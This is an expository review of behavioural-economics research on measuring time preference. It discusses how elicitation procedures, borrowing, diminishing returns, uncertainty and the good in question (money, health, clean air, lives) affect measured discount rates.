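People may also change their preferred date for an event when they see it as part of a series. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked students to plan five Saturday evenings. With one French dinner and four evenings at home, 89 per cent preferred the French dinner on the third Saturday and 11 per cent on the first. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, the share preferring the third Saturday for the French dinner fell to 51 per cent. Many people apparently wanted to keep the two good dinners apart.

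In another of their experiments, people imagined having two coupons for expensive dinners and said when they would use them. Without a deadline, they planned the first dinner for 3 weeks later and the second for 13 weeks later. When told that the coupons were valid for two years, they planned the dinners for 8 and 31 weeks later. The deadline led people to plan later dinners, perhaps because they spread them over the period given in the question.

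Studies in the early 1990s found that people like sequences of outcomes to improve over time. In one, 83 per cent preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to the same salaries in reverse order. Anyone who discounts money at a positive rate should prefer the larger salaries first.

Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, suspected that the preference for improving sequences depended on the procedure, because nearly every study had asked people to choose between sequences or rate them, so they tried other procedures. When 340 people considered a fancy French dinner and a plainer Greek one a month apart, 51 per cent preferred to have the better dinner last, but only 37 per cent would pay more for that order. In another experiment, 181 students considered a medical study that offered $2,000 now and $1,000 in a year. They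 named the payment in a year that would make a rival offer of $1,000 now equally good. Someone who likes improvement for its own sake might accept less than $2,000, but only 4 students did, and the mean answer was $2,711. On average, they wanted an extra $1,711 in a year to make up for losing $1,000 today, a discount rate of 71 per cent.

In one experiment, they offered volunteers money to eat three fluid ounces of ketchup. The volunteers would be paid that day, whenever they ate it. When they chose between eating it later that day, the next day or in three months, 81 per cent chose that day. Another group named the smallest payment they would accept for each date, and only 14 per cent asked for less to eat it that day than to eat it later. Most of those whose prices differed asked for more to eat it that day. So the discount rate tended to be negative when people chose and positive when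 they named prices, though the ketchup and the dates were the same.

### Rival explanations

One possible explanation is anchoring, in which the first number people see influences their later answers. Frederick and colleagues report that people are more likely to choose $120 next year over $100 now if an earlier question offered $103 than if it offered $140. Anchoring could also explain why the people in Hardisty's first study gave higher matching rates after working through choices with very large sums.

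This explanation is less consistent with how the order of offers on Hardisty's list affected rates. People who saw the largest later amounts first should have given higher rates, because those pairs imply the most discounting. They did so for losses but gave lower rates for gains, though with only 38 people the difference for gains could easily have been chance.

People may also treat the questions as clues to what the experimenter thinks is reasonable. Lists usually offer a sum now against a larger sum later, so people may infer that they ought to want compensation for waiting. Frederick made this point in a 2003 survey about saving lives, where respondents might see no other reason for being asked. This would explain why rates from lists change with the largest offer. But neither version of Frederick and Read's experiment gave a range of offers, and the answers still differed by a factor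 of fifty.

Other psychologists have suggested that choosing and matching direct people's attention differently. People who choose may concentrate on getting the money soon, whereas people who fill in an amount have to think about amounts. If that were the whole explanation, choosing would always produce the higher rate. Several earlier comparisons and Hardisty's first study found this, but Hardisty's second study found the opposite. Attention better explains the results with restaurant certificates, since students who saw only one date had less reason to think about time.

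Rubinstein (2003), in *"Economics and Psychology"?*, argues that people often don't discount when they compare two offers. In his account, a person first checks whether one offer is both larger and sooner. If neither is, she looks for similarities. If only the dates seem similar, she takes the larger amount, and if only the amounts seem similar, she takes the earlier date. She uses some other method only if this doesn't settle the choice.

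In a late 2002 experiment, 456 students in Tel Aviv and Princeton each answered one of two questions. Some chose between $467.00 on 17 June 2004 and $607.07 exactly a year later, and 45 per cent took the earlier payment. The others chose between $467.00 on 16 June 2005 and $467.39 the next day, and 54 per cent took the earlier payment. Waiting a day for the extra 39 cents returns 36 per cent a year when compounded, compared with 30 per cent for waiting the whole year, yet a smaller share of students chose to wait the day.

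Hyperbolic discounting can't explain this. A hyperbolic discounter is more impatient about the near future, so someone who refuses 39 cents for waiting a day in June 2005 should also refuse it for any earlier day. She should therefore refuse $142.35 (365 times 39 cents) for waiting the whole year that ends on that day, and the offer was only $140.07. So at least as many students should have refused to wait the year as the day. Different students answered the two questions, so no student gave contradictory answers. Rubinstein puts the probability of such a result by chance at about 3 per cent.

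Subadditive discounting would also explain these answers, because it makes people demand more per day for a single day than for a year. It doesn't explain the results of another of Rubinstein's experiments, in which Princeton students chose between two series of four payments. One series paid in March, June, September and November, and each payment was $3 smaller and one month earlier than its counterpart in the other series. Only 34 per cent chose the earlier series. Two weeks later, 54 per cent chose a single payment of $997 on 1 November over $1,000 on 1 December. Among the 81 students who answered both questions, 19 chose the earlier money when there was one payment but not when there were four, and 6 did the reverse.

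A hyperbolic discounter who gives up $3 to bring the last payment forward by a month should also do so for each of the three earlier payments. Every wait was one month, so dividing an interval can't explain the result. Rubinstein thinks the two lists of four dates looked much the same to the students, while four payments of $1,000 looked better than four of $997.

His account is plausible for offers with nearly equal numbers, but he doesn't specify in advance which dates or amounts people will find similar, so a supporter can choose the similarities after seeing the answers. It also applies only to comparisons, so it can't explain what people charge for eating ketchup.

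Frederick and Loewenstein favour a broader explanation, constructed preference. On this view, people have many reasons to want something sooner or later, and form a preference by combining whichever reasons come to mind. Someone choosing when to eat ketchup thinks about getting it over with, while someone naming a price for eating it thinks about money, and it seems odd to charge less for doing an unpleasant job sooner. Experiments on hastening and delaying support this explanation. Asking people about getting a gift certificate later, rather than sooner, changes whether they first think of reasons to wait or reasons to have it now. That order affects how many reasons of each kind they produce, and the balance of reasons predicts how much they discount.

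Frederick and Loewenstein made two correct predictions, which counts against the possible objection that constructed preference can accommodate any result. They expected that people who distributed events over several years would tend to divide them equally, and that people who named prices would show a weaker preference for improvement. About half the people who distributed films, massages, dinners or headaches over the years spread them roughly evenly, and the rest were about equally likely to put more of the good things early or late.

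Another objection is that people have a settled preference but misreport it. One experiment partly tests this. When 140 Princeton students saw the questions about preferring and paying for the two dinners side by side, 131 gave the same answer to both, usually that the French dinner should come first. But their answer depended on the order of the questions. When the question about paying came first, 76 per cent would pay more to have the French dinner first, compared with 56 per cent when the question about preferring came first. The order shouldn't have affected students with a settled preference, unless they were answering carelessly. So comparing the questions made most students consistent, but it did not lead them all to discover a preference they already held.

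### Whether the ranking is stable

Even if measured discount rates depend on how the question is asked, they might still show who is more impatient than whom. If everyone's rate rises when the offers get larger, the most impatient person on one list may also be the most impatient on another. Intelligence tests work in a similar way. According to Frederick and colleagues, a psychological trait is useful if it stays fairly constant in a person over time, predicts behaviour in many situations, and produces high correlations between different measures of it. Intelligence does well on all three criteria, and they think time preference does worse.

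The best evidence for a stable ranking comes from Hardisty's first study, in which people's rates from matching and from choosing had a rank correlation of 0.52. A correlation of 1 would mean that both methods put people in the same order, and 0 that the orders were unrelated. The 0.52 may be too high because people answered by one method soon after the other, and the effect of order suggests that they carried something over from the first task to the second. The figure also combines people who considered gains with people who considered losses. Losses produced lower rates with every method, so combining the groups would create some correlation even if the rankings within each group were unrelated.

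Neither problem affects the links between measured rates and behaviour. The rates were at least somewhat related to smoking, saving and credit-card debt. Hardisty and colleagues conclude that time preferences are partly a stable difference between people and partly something people construct as they answer.

Frederick and Loewenstein found much less stability across different experiences. They asked people to distribute massages, and then headaches, over several years. If some people generally cared less about the future, they would take their massages early and put their headaches off. The correlation between the two was 0.03 in one group and 0.05 in another. This study kept the procedure the same and changed the good, so it doesn't directly contradict Hardisty's finding. People may also spread out massages because they tire of them, and headaches because they couldn't cope with many at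 once, whatever their discount rate. Together, the results are consistent with a fairly stable ranking of people by how much they discount money, which doesn't carry over to pleasure and pain.

Even a perfectly stable ranking would not give anyone's discount rate. A lender needs only the ranking to judge which of two applicants is more likely to fall behind on repayments, but an adviser deciding how much a client should save for next year needs the rate itself. The measured rate can depend on the list used. The typical person in Hardisty's studies had a rate of 159 per cent on one list and 82 per cent on the other.

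## What else is mixed into a measured rate

Giving everyone the same list of offers would make their rates comparable, but it would not show what the rates measure. A person may want money early because she cares less about next year, but also because she is in debt, expects prices to rise, or doubts that the later payment will come.

Cohen and colleagues call choices between payments at different dates "money earlier or later" tasks, and found them in more than 60 per cent of the 222 papers they collected. Inferring a person's pure time preference from the discount rate implied by her choices about money requires assumptions about everything else that affects those choices.

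### Borrowing and lending

A woman who can borrow and save at 5 per cent is offered either $100 today or $110 in a year. However impatient she is, she should take the $110. She can borrow $100, spend it today, repay $105 next year and still have $5 left. If the later offer is only $103, she should take the $100 however patient she is, because it will grow to $105 in the bank. Anyone who reasons this way makes choices that imply a discount rate of exactly 5 per cent. Access to credit and savings therefore lowers the measured rates of impatient people and raises those of patient ones.

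Most people pay more to borrow than they earn on savings. Someone with credit-card debt at 20 per cent interest can use $100 today to avoid owing $120 next year, so her measured rate will be at least 20 per cent even if she cares equally about both years.

In 1999 the economists Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams assumed that an answer reveals a person's discount rate if it falls between the rate she earns on savings and the rate she pays on loans. Cubitt and Read later showed that even this assumption doesn't hold. Suppose a woman cares equally about her well-being at two dates, has no other money, and gets well-being equal to the square root of what she spends at each date. She would rather spend $20 later, which gives her 4.47 units of well-being, than $15 now, which gives her 3.87. But if she takes the $15 now, she can spend $7.50 at each date and get 5.48 units in all. She therefore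 takes the earlier money, which looks like a discount rate of at least 33 per cent, although her pure time preference is zero.

Interest rates explain only part of people's choices in experiments. According to *Measuring time preferences: A comparison of experimental methods* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger, 2015), Coller and Williams explained the reasoning about interest to some participants, but those participants' answers still varied more than borrowing and saving rates could justify.

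Most researchers go to the other extreme and assume that people spend the money as soon as it arrives. They did so in nearly 90 per cent of the papers in Cohen and colleagues' collection. Yet when Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales let people choose between an immediate cheque and a larger one in two weeks, more than half of those who took the immediate cheque waited over two weeks to cash it. Ordinary households seem to fall between the extremes. Broda and Parker estimate that Americans spent about 65 per cent of their 2008 tax rebates within three months, which is far faster than spreading the money over a lifetime but far slower than spending it all on arrival.

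### What the later money will be worth

An extra dollar usually adds less well-being the more a person has to spend. Ignoring this makes people look more impatient than they are. Suppose a man values $100 now and $200 in a year equally. His discount rate on money is 100 per cent. If his well-being is the square root of the amount, $100 gives him 10 units and $200 gives him 14.1. So 14.1 units next year are worth 10 today, and his discount rate on well-being is about 41 per cent.

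The size of this correction depends on what else he is spending. If he would spend $100 at each date anyway, the extra $100 raises his well-being from 10 to 14.1, and the extra $200 raises it from 10 to 17.3. His discount rate on well-being is then 77 per cent. If he would spend $1,000 at each date anyway, the rate is 96 per cent. A researcher will therefore make a much larger correction by comparing the payment with one day's spending than by comparing it with several weeks' spending.

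Experiments consistently find that people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. If diminishing returns were the main reason for high rates, we would expect the opposite, because returns diminish further for large sums.

Inflation also raises measured rates. If prices rise by 4 per cent a year, $104 next year buys what $100 buys today, so someone with no time preference will have a measured rate of 4 per cent. Krupka and Stephens studied 1,194 Americans who answered questions about earlier and later money between 1972 and 1974, when inflation was climbing. The respondents' measured rates rose by 35 percentage points. US inflation rose by less than ten points, so inflation can't explain the whole increase. Rates fell in households whose finances improved, which suggests that shortage of cash also contributed.

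People who expect to be richer later will look impatient too. With an η of 1 in the Ramsey equation, a student who expects to spend 25 per cent more next year, when she has a job, will want $1.25 then for each dollar she gives up today, even if her pure time preference is zero. Someone about to retire on a small pension expects to have less to spend later, so a dollar will be worth more to him then, and his measured rate may be below zero.

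Carvalho, Meier and Wang found that low-income Americans' preference for immediate money differed before and after payday, but their choices about when to do some work did not differ significantly.

Anticipation and dread usually lower measured rates, as with the students who would pay more to avoid a shock in ten years than to avoid one now. These feelings probably matter less for a $20 payment than for a kiss or a shock, but correcting for them would make people look more impatient.

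### Doubt about payment

Doubt about a later payment raises the measured rate, and can also make it fall as the delay gets longer. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the experimenter will forget any payment he doesn't make on the spot. She will want the same extra amount to cover that risk whether she waits a week or a year, so her yearly rate will be far higher for the week and she will look like a hyperbolic discounter. Anyone who wants a fixed sum for having to wait at all will show the same pattern.

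Frederick and colleagues report an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma (1995) that suggests how much certainty matters. When both payments were certain, 82 per cent of respondents chose 100 florins immediately over 110 florins in a month. When each payment had only a 50 per cent chance of arriving, 39 per cent chose the earlier payment.

If people multiplied the value of each payment by its probability, halving both chances would not have changed their choices. One explanation is that they never regarded the later payment as quite certain. If they thought it had a 90 per cent chance of arriving, the first choice was between certainty and 90 per cent, and the second between 50 and 45 per cent. Many people mind losing certainty much more than a proportionally equal fall from 50 per cent. If so, about half of those who took the immediate money did so because it was safe. But the probabilities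 may also have distracted people from the dates.

Experimenters can reduce the doubt by delaying both payments, so that both depend on the same promise. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues report in *Discounting Behavior* (2014) that this lowered Coller and Williams's average rate by just over 30 percentage points, from 71 per cent. It isn't clear how much of the fall came from equal trust in the two payments, because the delay also removes the appeal of having money today.

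Another remedy is to make the later payment as reliable as the immediate one. Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger paid students by cheque through locked campus mailboxes, whatever the payment date. The students addressed their own envelopes and received a business card with contact details in case a payment went missing. Afterwards, all of them said they had expected to be paid on time. Their choices showed almost no special preference for immediate money.

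### Measuring attitudes to risk and time together

To correct for diminishing returns, researchers need to know how quickly the value of extra money falls. Andersen and colleagues used gambles to measure this in 2009, in a representative sample of 413 Danish adults. Each person made 40 choices between an earlier sum and a larger one up to a year later, and 40 choices between gambles. One choice was between an even chance of 2,000 or 1,600 kroner and an even chance of 3,850 or 100 kroner. (A dollar was worth about five kroner.) The second gamble pays more on average, 1,975 kroner compared with 1,800, but a person for whom each extra krone matters less may prefer the first. The researchers then estimated the discount rate and the degree of diminishing returns that together best fitted all the answers.

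Andersen and colleagues estimated a discount rate of 8.9 per cent a year after correcting for the diminishing returns to money that they inferred from the gambles. Without the correction, the estimate would have been 18.3 per cent. A person who discounts money at that higher rate finds 3,000 kroner now as good as 3,549 in a year. But if people add each payment to an ordinary day's spending of 130 kroner, as Andersen and colleagues assumed, diminishing returns mean that 3,549 kroner adds only 8.7 per cent more well-being than 3,000.

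The rate hardly changed with the delay. Under the simple hyperbolic function it was 9.25 per cent for one day and 8.85 per cent for a year. The quasi-hyperbolic β was indistinguishable from 1, which means people gave no extra weight to immediate payments.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that people spend the money in a day. If they spent gamble winnings in a day but dated payments over a month, the 8.7 per cent in the example would become 15 per cent. The same researchers tried different periods in an earlier study of 253 Danes and found that the data fitted best if people spent dated payments in a day. But Cohen and colleagues point out that this calculation assumes people spend gamble winnings that fast. Both assumptions are hard to reconcile with the cheques that people left uncashed for two weeks.

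Laury, McInnes and Swarthout avoided having to measure diminishing returns. They offered 103 American students a chance of winning $200 in three weeks or a slightly better chance of winning $200 nine weeks after that. Because the prize is always $200, its value cancels out. Someone who finds a 50 per cent chance at the earlier date as good as a 51 per cent chance at the later one has a discount rate of about 12 per cent a year, close to the average of 12.2 per cent they reported.

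Cheung (2016), in *Recent Developments in the Experimental Elicitation of Time Preference*, doubts that students in this task were weighing the wait. A third of them switched to the later prize as soon as the chance of receiving it rose from 50 to 50.1 per cent. They may have been very patient or may have looked only at the probabilities.

### Letting people split the money

Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) thought diminishing returns should be measurable from choices about time, without gambles. Their method, the convex time budget, lets a person divide a sum between two dates and pays a bonus for each dollar she postpones. Someone with strongly diminishing returns will want some money at both dates, while someone who values each extra dollar nearly as much as the last will put everything on whichever date gives the better deal.

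The 97 students put all the money on the earlier date in 17 per cent of their choices and all of it on the later date in 52 per cent. Andreoni and Sprenger therefore estimated very weakly diminishing returns to money. Their estimate was 0.08, compared with 0.74 in the earlier Danish study, on the usual scale where 0 means that well-being rises in proportion to money and 0.5 means that it rises with the square root. They estimated a discount rate of 30 per cent.

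Harrison, Lau and Rutström objected that the statistical method fitted the average division, which few students had chosen. Using a method that fitted the whole range of choices, they got an estimate of −0.36 from the same data, which implies that each extra dollar was worth more than the last. That is hard to believe, but the students' choices still don't fit the estimates from gambles. People for whom extra money lost value as quickly as it did in the Danish study would rarely have put all their money on one date.

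Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger tried both methods on the same 58 students. Using gambles reduced the estimated discount rate from 102 to 47 per cent, while convex time budgets gave 74 per cent, with a margin of error that easily includes 47. The two methods differed more clearly in their estimates of diminishing returns. The gambles imply that a typical student would swap an even chance of $20 or nothing for a certain $5.67, while the time budgets imply that she would want $9.62.

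The researchers then used each student's estimates to predict her other choices. Estimates from the gambles correctly predicted only 16 per cent of the divisions in the time budgets, because they implied much more even splits than the students chose. Estimates from the time budgets were better than those from the gambles at predicting what students would accept today for giving up $25 later, but much worse at predicting students' choices in the gambles.

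Cheung found a similar result with simpler choices. He offered 122 Australian students pairs of payment plans. Every plan paid some money on both dates, but some split it more evenly than others. The students preferred the more even plans, but only slightly. He estimated diminishing returns at 0.02 from these choices and 0.55 from the same students' gambles.

| Study | Participants | Rate on money | Corrected rate | Source of the correction |
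|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen and colleagues, 2008 | 253 Danes | 25.2% | 10.1% | gambles |
| Andersen and colleagues, 2014 | 413 Danes | 18.3% | 8.9% | gambles |
| Laury and colleagues, 2012 | 103 US students | 55.5% | 14.1% | gambles |
| Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger, 2015 | 58 US students | 102% | 47% | gambles |
| Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger, 2015 | the same students | 102% | 74% | divided payments |
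| Cheung, 2015 | 122 Australian students | 63.9% | 62.6% | dated payment plans |

Corrections based on gambles more than halve the rate in every study, while corrections based on dated payments reduce it by little more than a quarter at most. This may be because people avoid gambles for reasons unrelated to diminishing returns, such as disliking risk itself. If so, applying the gamble-based correction to choices about time would reduce the rate too much.

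But the choices about time may understate diminishing returns. A student with savings or a credit card can already spread her spending over time, so she doesn't need to spread the experimenter's payments. She should take whichever plan is worth most at the interest rate she faces and rearrange the money herself. That would make her well-being look proportional to money even if it isn't. Andreoni and Sprenger acknowledged in a later comment that borrowing and lending could produce results like theirs.

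Attema and colleagues asked about repeated payments of €20, so they needed neither gambles nor a measure of diminishing returns. Someone who values €20 a week for the first 24 weeks of a year as much as €20 a week for the remaining 28 has a discount rate of about 35 per cent, which was the estimate for their 104 Dutch students. This did not differ significantly from the rate they got with a gamble-based correction, so the two approaches sometimes agree. But this method again relies on the most doubtful assumption, that students spend each €20 when it arrives.

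### Choices about work

People can't save effort the way they save money, so Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) asked participants to decide how much of a tedious task to do in different weeks. When the time came, some participants could revise their plans, and they tended to postpone more of the work.

Cohen and colleagues report that the study estimated β at 0.90 for effort and 0.97 for money, both reliably below 1. With a β of 0.90, a hundred minutes of work today seems as bad as about 111 minutes later, leaving aside tiredness and any discounting between later dates. One would expect β to be lower for effort than for money if people can rearrange money but not work.

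The experimenters still didn't control the rest of the participants' day. Someone who does an unpleasant hour in the experiment may take the evening off from other chores, so the hour is less of a burden than it seems. β also isn't a yearly rate, so it can't be compared with the Danish 8.9 per cent.

### Poor foresight and difficult sums

All these methods are meant to isolate a time preference from other influences. Two recent accounts suggest that people could discount in the familiar pattern even without one.

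Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, imagine a person who cares equally about all dates but sees distant ones less clearly. When she thinks about a future reward, she gets an impression of its value that is right on average but includes random error. The error grows with the delay. Because she knows her impressions are unreliable, she adjusts them towards the value of a typical reward of that kind. Her estimate is

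μ + D(t)·(s − μ), with D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

where μ is the typical value, s is her impression and t is the delay. α is the variance of the error at a delay of one year, divided by the variance in value among rewards of that kind. If μ is zero, her estimate is on average the true value multiplied by D(t), which is the simple hyperbolic discount function. She has no preference for the present and simply knows less about later rewards.

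The same formula implies negative discounting for disappointing rewards. Suppose α is 0.2, a typical trip is worth 50 units and this one is worth only 20. Her average estimate is then 25 when the trip is a year off and 40 when it is ten years off. The account therefore explains ordinary discounting only if people compare rewards with something less valuable. Gabaix and Laibson expect this to be the usual case, because real events tend to be more extreme than people's prior expectations.

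The model predicts more patience in people who have experience with a decision or more time to think about it, and some evidence fits this. Monkeys discounted rewards at about 10 per cent a second in an abstract computer task but hardly discounted them when a similar task resembled foraging. The model is less convincing for small payments after short waits, since a student should have little trouble imagining what $20 will be worth to her next week.

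The model also predicts that people won't want to restrict their own later choices, because they will know more by then. Yet Ashraf, Karlan and Yin found that about a quarter of the people they studied in the rural Philippines were willing to put savings in an account that restricted withdrawals and paid no extra interest. At least some people seem to expect self-control problems. Gabaix and Laibson themselves say that poor foresight exists alongside true discounting.

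Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea proposed a different explanation in *Complexity and Time* (2023). They suspected that people find it hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth, so they removed the delay and kept the arithmetic. For example, a researcher might tell someone that $100 will shrink by 4 per cent twelve times over, and that she will receive today whatever is left. The right answer is about $61 and doesn't depend on her patience. People made errors that looked like hyperbolic discounting, reducing the value too much when there were few steps and too little when there were many. These errors also predicted how the same people answered questions with real delays.

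This is good evidence that a discount rate can fall with delay because people find the problem hard. It is weaker evidence on whether people would discount at all if they found the problem easy. Someone who doesn't adjust enough for the length of a delay will seem too impatient over a month but too patient over twenty years, so correcting her mistakes would lower her short-run rate and raise her long-run one. People who choose between $100 now and $120 later also may not attempt any such calculation.

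### How much would remain

Frederick and colleagues suspected that, with adequate controls, many choices would imply much lower rates of time preference, possibly zero. The Danish results are consistent with this. The remaining 8.9 per cent still includes inflation and any rise in income people expected. Many of the higher rates come from students with small sums at stake and little cash, for whom explanations other than time preference are especially plausible.

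Pure time preference could still be higher than 8.9 per cent. A very impatient Dane who could borrow at a moderate rate should have taken the larger later payment and borrowed against it, which would have hidden her impatience. The corrected rate also depends heavily on what researchers assume. In the example of $100 now and $200 in a year, replacing the square root with the more sharply diminishing returns from the earlier Danish study lowers the rate on well-being from 41 per cent to 20, and assuming still more sharply diminishing returns can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

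More direct support comes from a survey by Barsky and colleagues, who asked 116 Americans over 50 how they would spread their consumption over many years if savings earned no real interest. Most preferred a level or rising path, which implies a discount rate of zero or below. The question avoided most of the problems with dated payments, but it was hypothetical, and people tend to prefer improving sequences when they see them laid out.

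Laibson and colleagues (2017) still estimated a low β from Americans' saving and borrowing after allowing for several financial reasons for wanting money early, including uncertain incomes, limits on credit, and assets that are hard to sell. Their estimate of β was 0.50, with a long-run discount factor of 0.96, or a discount rate of about 4 per cent a year. The low β helps to explain why the same households build up pensions and home equity while borrowing on credit cards, though limited attention or poor foresight might explain some of this.

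On this evidence, pure time preference between one future year and another is probably much lower than most measured rates, and could well be close to zero. The extra weight on the immediate present is harder to attribute to other factors, because it appears in choices about work as well as in household debt. No study has yet corrected for borrowing, diminishing returns, doubt, expectations and mistakes all in the same people, so nobody knows whether the rate left after those corrections would be zero.

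## Whether the rate depends on the good

Most of the experiments that tried to isolate a time preference offered people money. But people also weigh the present against the future when they choose a medical treatment, vote on air pollution or decide which lives a government should save first. If they discount health or lives differently from money, a rate measured in dollars is a poor guide to those choices.

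To separate the effect of the good on the discount rate from the effect of the procedure, a researcher would have to ask the same people about several goods, using several procedures for each.

Two invented groups show what the full design would reveal.

| | Money, choosing | Money, matching | Health, choosing | Health, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Group B | 20% | 40% | 50% | 30% |

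In group A, matching raises the rate by 20 percentage points for either good, and health raises it by 10 points under either procedure. Statisticians measure variation by squaring each rate's distance from the average, which is 35 per cent here. By that measure, the procedure accounts for 80 per cent of the variation and the good for 20 per cent.

In group B, changing the procedure moves every rate by 20 points, upwards for money and downwards for health. These shifts cancel out, so choosing and matching both average 35 per cent and the effect of the procedure does not appear in the averages. The good accounts for 20 per cent of the variation. The other 80 per cent comes from the particular combination of good and procedure, which statisticians call an interaction.

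Researchers have mostly run parts of this design, changing the good and keeping the procedure, or the reverse.

### Money, clean air and health

Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, used the same procedure for different goods. In their first study, 65 people worked through a list of choices between winning $250 immediately and winning a different sum in a year. They used similar lists to choose when to pay a parking fine and when to have three weeks of cleaner or dirtier air. Instead of air quality, some people considered better public transport and a strike by rubbish collectors. People traded days of clean air now for days of clean air later, so nobody had to put a price on clean air.

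The second study also measured discount rates for twelve weeks of better or worse health. Its 118 participants came from the ten American postcode areas with the worst air. The table gives the average discount rates over one year.

| Good | Study 1, gain | Study 1, loss | Study 2, gain | Study 2, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 35% | 6% | 58% | 7% |
| Air quality | 45% | 8% | 45% | 13% |
| Transport (gain), rubbish (loss) | 49% | 9% | | |
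| Health | | | 77% | −1% |

The rates for money and air did not differ significantly in either study. People discounted health gains more than the other gains, and health losses less than the other losses, but these differences were modest. The difference between gains and losses was much larger. In the second study, people wanted $395 in a year to give up $250 now, but would pay only $267.50 in a year to avoid paying $250 now.

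Hardisty and Weber suggest that health arouses stronger feelings, which make people want things sooner. That could explain why participants were impatient for better health, but it explains their answers about losses less well. Someone who gives extra weight to the present should want to put an illness off, yet 43 per cent of participants either didn't mind when it came or preferred to have it now. Dread seems a better explanation for those answers.

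People discount losses less than gains, and this misled several earlier researchers into concluding that people discount the environment less than money. Their evidence included surveys in which 30 to 50 per cent of respondents didn't discount environmental risks at all, but those surveys asked about losses, while most studies of money ask about gains. In the first study, 35 per cent of participants had a rate of zero or below for dirtier air and 28 per cent did for the parking fine, compared with 3 per cent for cleaner air and 0 per cent for winning money.

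A third study, with 146 people, measured discount rates for 28 days of cleaner or dirtier air and for 28 days of gaining or paying $9 a day. Again the rates for the two goods did not differ significantly. The yearly rate for air fell as the delay grew, much as it does for money. On average, participants judged 28 days of dirtier air now to be as bad as 34 days starting in a year (a yearly rate of about 21 per cent) or 58 days starting in ten years (about 8 per cent).

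This is reasonable evidence that people discount money and clean air at similar rates when the questions are similar. But the similarity of the questions may have helped produce the similar rates. In the first study, every list ran from about 0.9 to 1.6 times the immediate amount, so people saw the same range of rates for every good, and the range of offers is known to influence answers about money. In the third study, people tended to discount whichever gain they considered first more heavily, whether it was money or air. The samples were also too small to rule out moderate differences between goods.

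The discount rate for winning $250 also rose from 35 to 58 per cent between the first study and the second, although the prize and the delay were the same. The second study listed the offers in the opposite order, changed some of the wording and recruited different people. Whatever the cause, the rise of 23 percentage points is larger than the gap between money and health within the second study.

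### Other comparisons with money

Other researchers have found bigger differences between money and other goods. A review by Odum, Becker and colleagues (2020), *Delay Discounting of Different Outcomes*, reports that people discount other rewards more steeply than money. In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang combined published estimates of β, which measures the extra weight people give to immediate rewards (a lower β means more weight). After allowing for selective reporting, they put β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. At these values, people want about 6 per cent more money to accept any wait at all, and 33 per cent more of other rewards, before ordinary discounting. The estimate for effort fell between those for money and for rewards that people consume.

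Part of this gap may arise because people can borrow and save money but not good health. If so, choices about money obscure how much people care about the timing of their well-being, and they may care equally in both cases.

Studies disagree about whether people discount money or health more. Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020), in *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, cite a 2018 experiment by Attema and colleagues in which people discounted an increase in purchasing power more than relief from back pain. Hardisty and Weber's participants, given a year's delay, discounted a general improvement in health more than money. Health covers many different experiences, and a rate for one may not apply to another.

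### Whether patient people are patient about everything

Two goods can have the same average discount rate even if different people are patient about each. In experiments beginning with Chapman and Elstein (1995), Chapman found that a person's discount rates for money only weakly predicted their rates for health. According to Hardisty and Weber, the correlations were 0.1 to 0.4 between the two goods and 0.6 to 0.8 within either one. Even at a correlation of 0.4, rates for one good account for only 16 per cent of the variation in rates for the other.

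People's discount rates correlate highly between questions about the same good, but less between money and health. Psychologists call this domain independence, and it seems to show that people have one time preference for money and another for health. Hardisty and Weber object that the correlations within each good were high because the studies repeated nearly the same question with different amounts and delays. When Chapman and two colleagues compared different scenarios about improved health, the correlation was only about 0.4. So the contrast may depend less on the goods than on how similar the questions are.

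Their second study supports this. People's discount rates for winning money correlated at 0.35 with their rates for better health, but at only 0.05 with their rates for paying money. To predict how someone discounts a health gain, it would be better to ask about a money gain than about a health loss.

The correlations varied a good deal across the three studies. Between rates for gains in money and rates for gains in air quality, they were 0.68, 0.26 and 0.21. The pattern also had exceptions. In the first study, rates for winning money correlated at 0.46 with rates for rubbish in the streets, although one is a gain and the other a loss.

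This may also explain a result that looked like strong evidence against a general time preference. Frederick and Loewenstein found almost no correlation between how people spread massages over the years and how they spread headaches. Massages are a gain and headaches are a loss, so we would expect a low correlation even if people discounted all gains consistently.

Odum and colleagues also found that people who discount money steeply tend to discount other goods steeply too. They regard discounting as partly a stable trait and partly a response to the particular good. The correlations above are consistent with that view, but they are too low to infer a person's rate for health from her rate for money.

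Changing the procedure also changes how people rank by discount rate. Hardisty and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between matching and choosing, which is well below 1 but higher than most of the correlations between goods. This comparison is rough because the studies used different people and different measures of correlation.

### Lives saved now or later

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1991), in *Discounting Human Lives*, used telephone surveys to measure how many future lives the public considers equal to one life today. They asked people to choose on behalf of society. One question described two programmes that cost the same, when the government could afford only one. Programme A would save 100 people from dying of pollution now, and programme B would save 200 people in 50 years.

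The question was abstract because, in early tests, people who heard about real programmes, such as cleaning up toxic waste, thought about the details of the programme and paid less attention to the dates and numbers.

In November 1990, about 1,000 households in Maryland answered questions about delays of 25 or 100 years. In March 1991, about 600 households in and around Washington answered a question about a delay of 50 years. Each household then answered a second question that depended on its first answer. In Maryland, for example, if people chose to save lives in the present, the second question increased the number of lives the later programme would save.

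The average discount rates fell as the delay grew. The last column shows how many later lives equal one life today at each rate.

| Delay | Average yearly rate | Later lives equal to one life today |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 8% | 7 |
| 50 years | 6% | 18 |
| 100 years | 3% | 19 |

The published rates are rounded, and small changes in them would alter the last two figures considerably. Still, doubling the delay from 50 to 100 years seems to have made little difference. The researchers could reject the hypothesis that people apply a constant rate. In a later survey, which Guyse and colleagues cite, Cropper's team found a discount rate of 16.8 per cent for a delay of five years and 3.8 per cent for a delay of 100 years.

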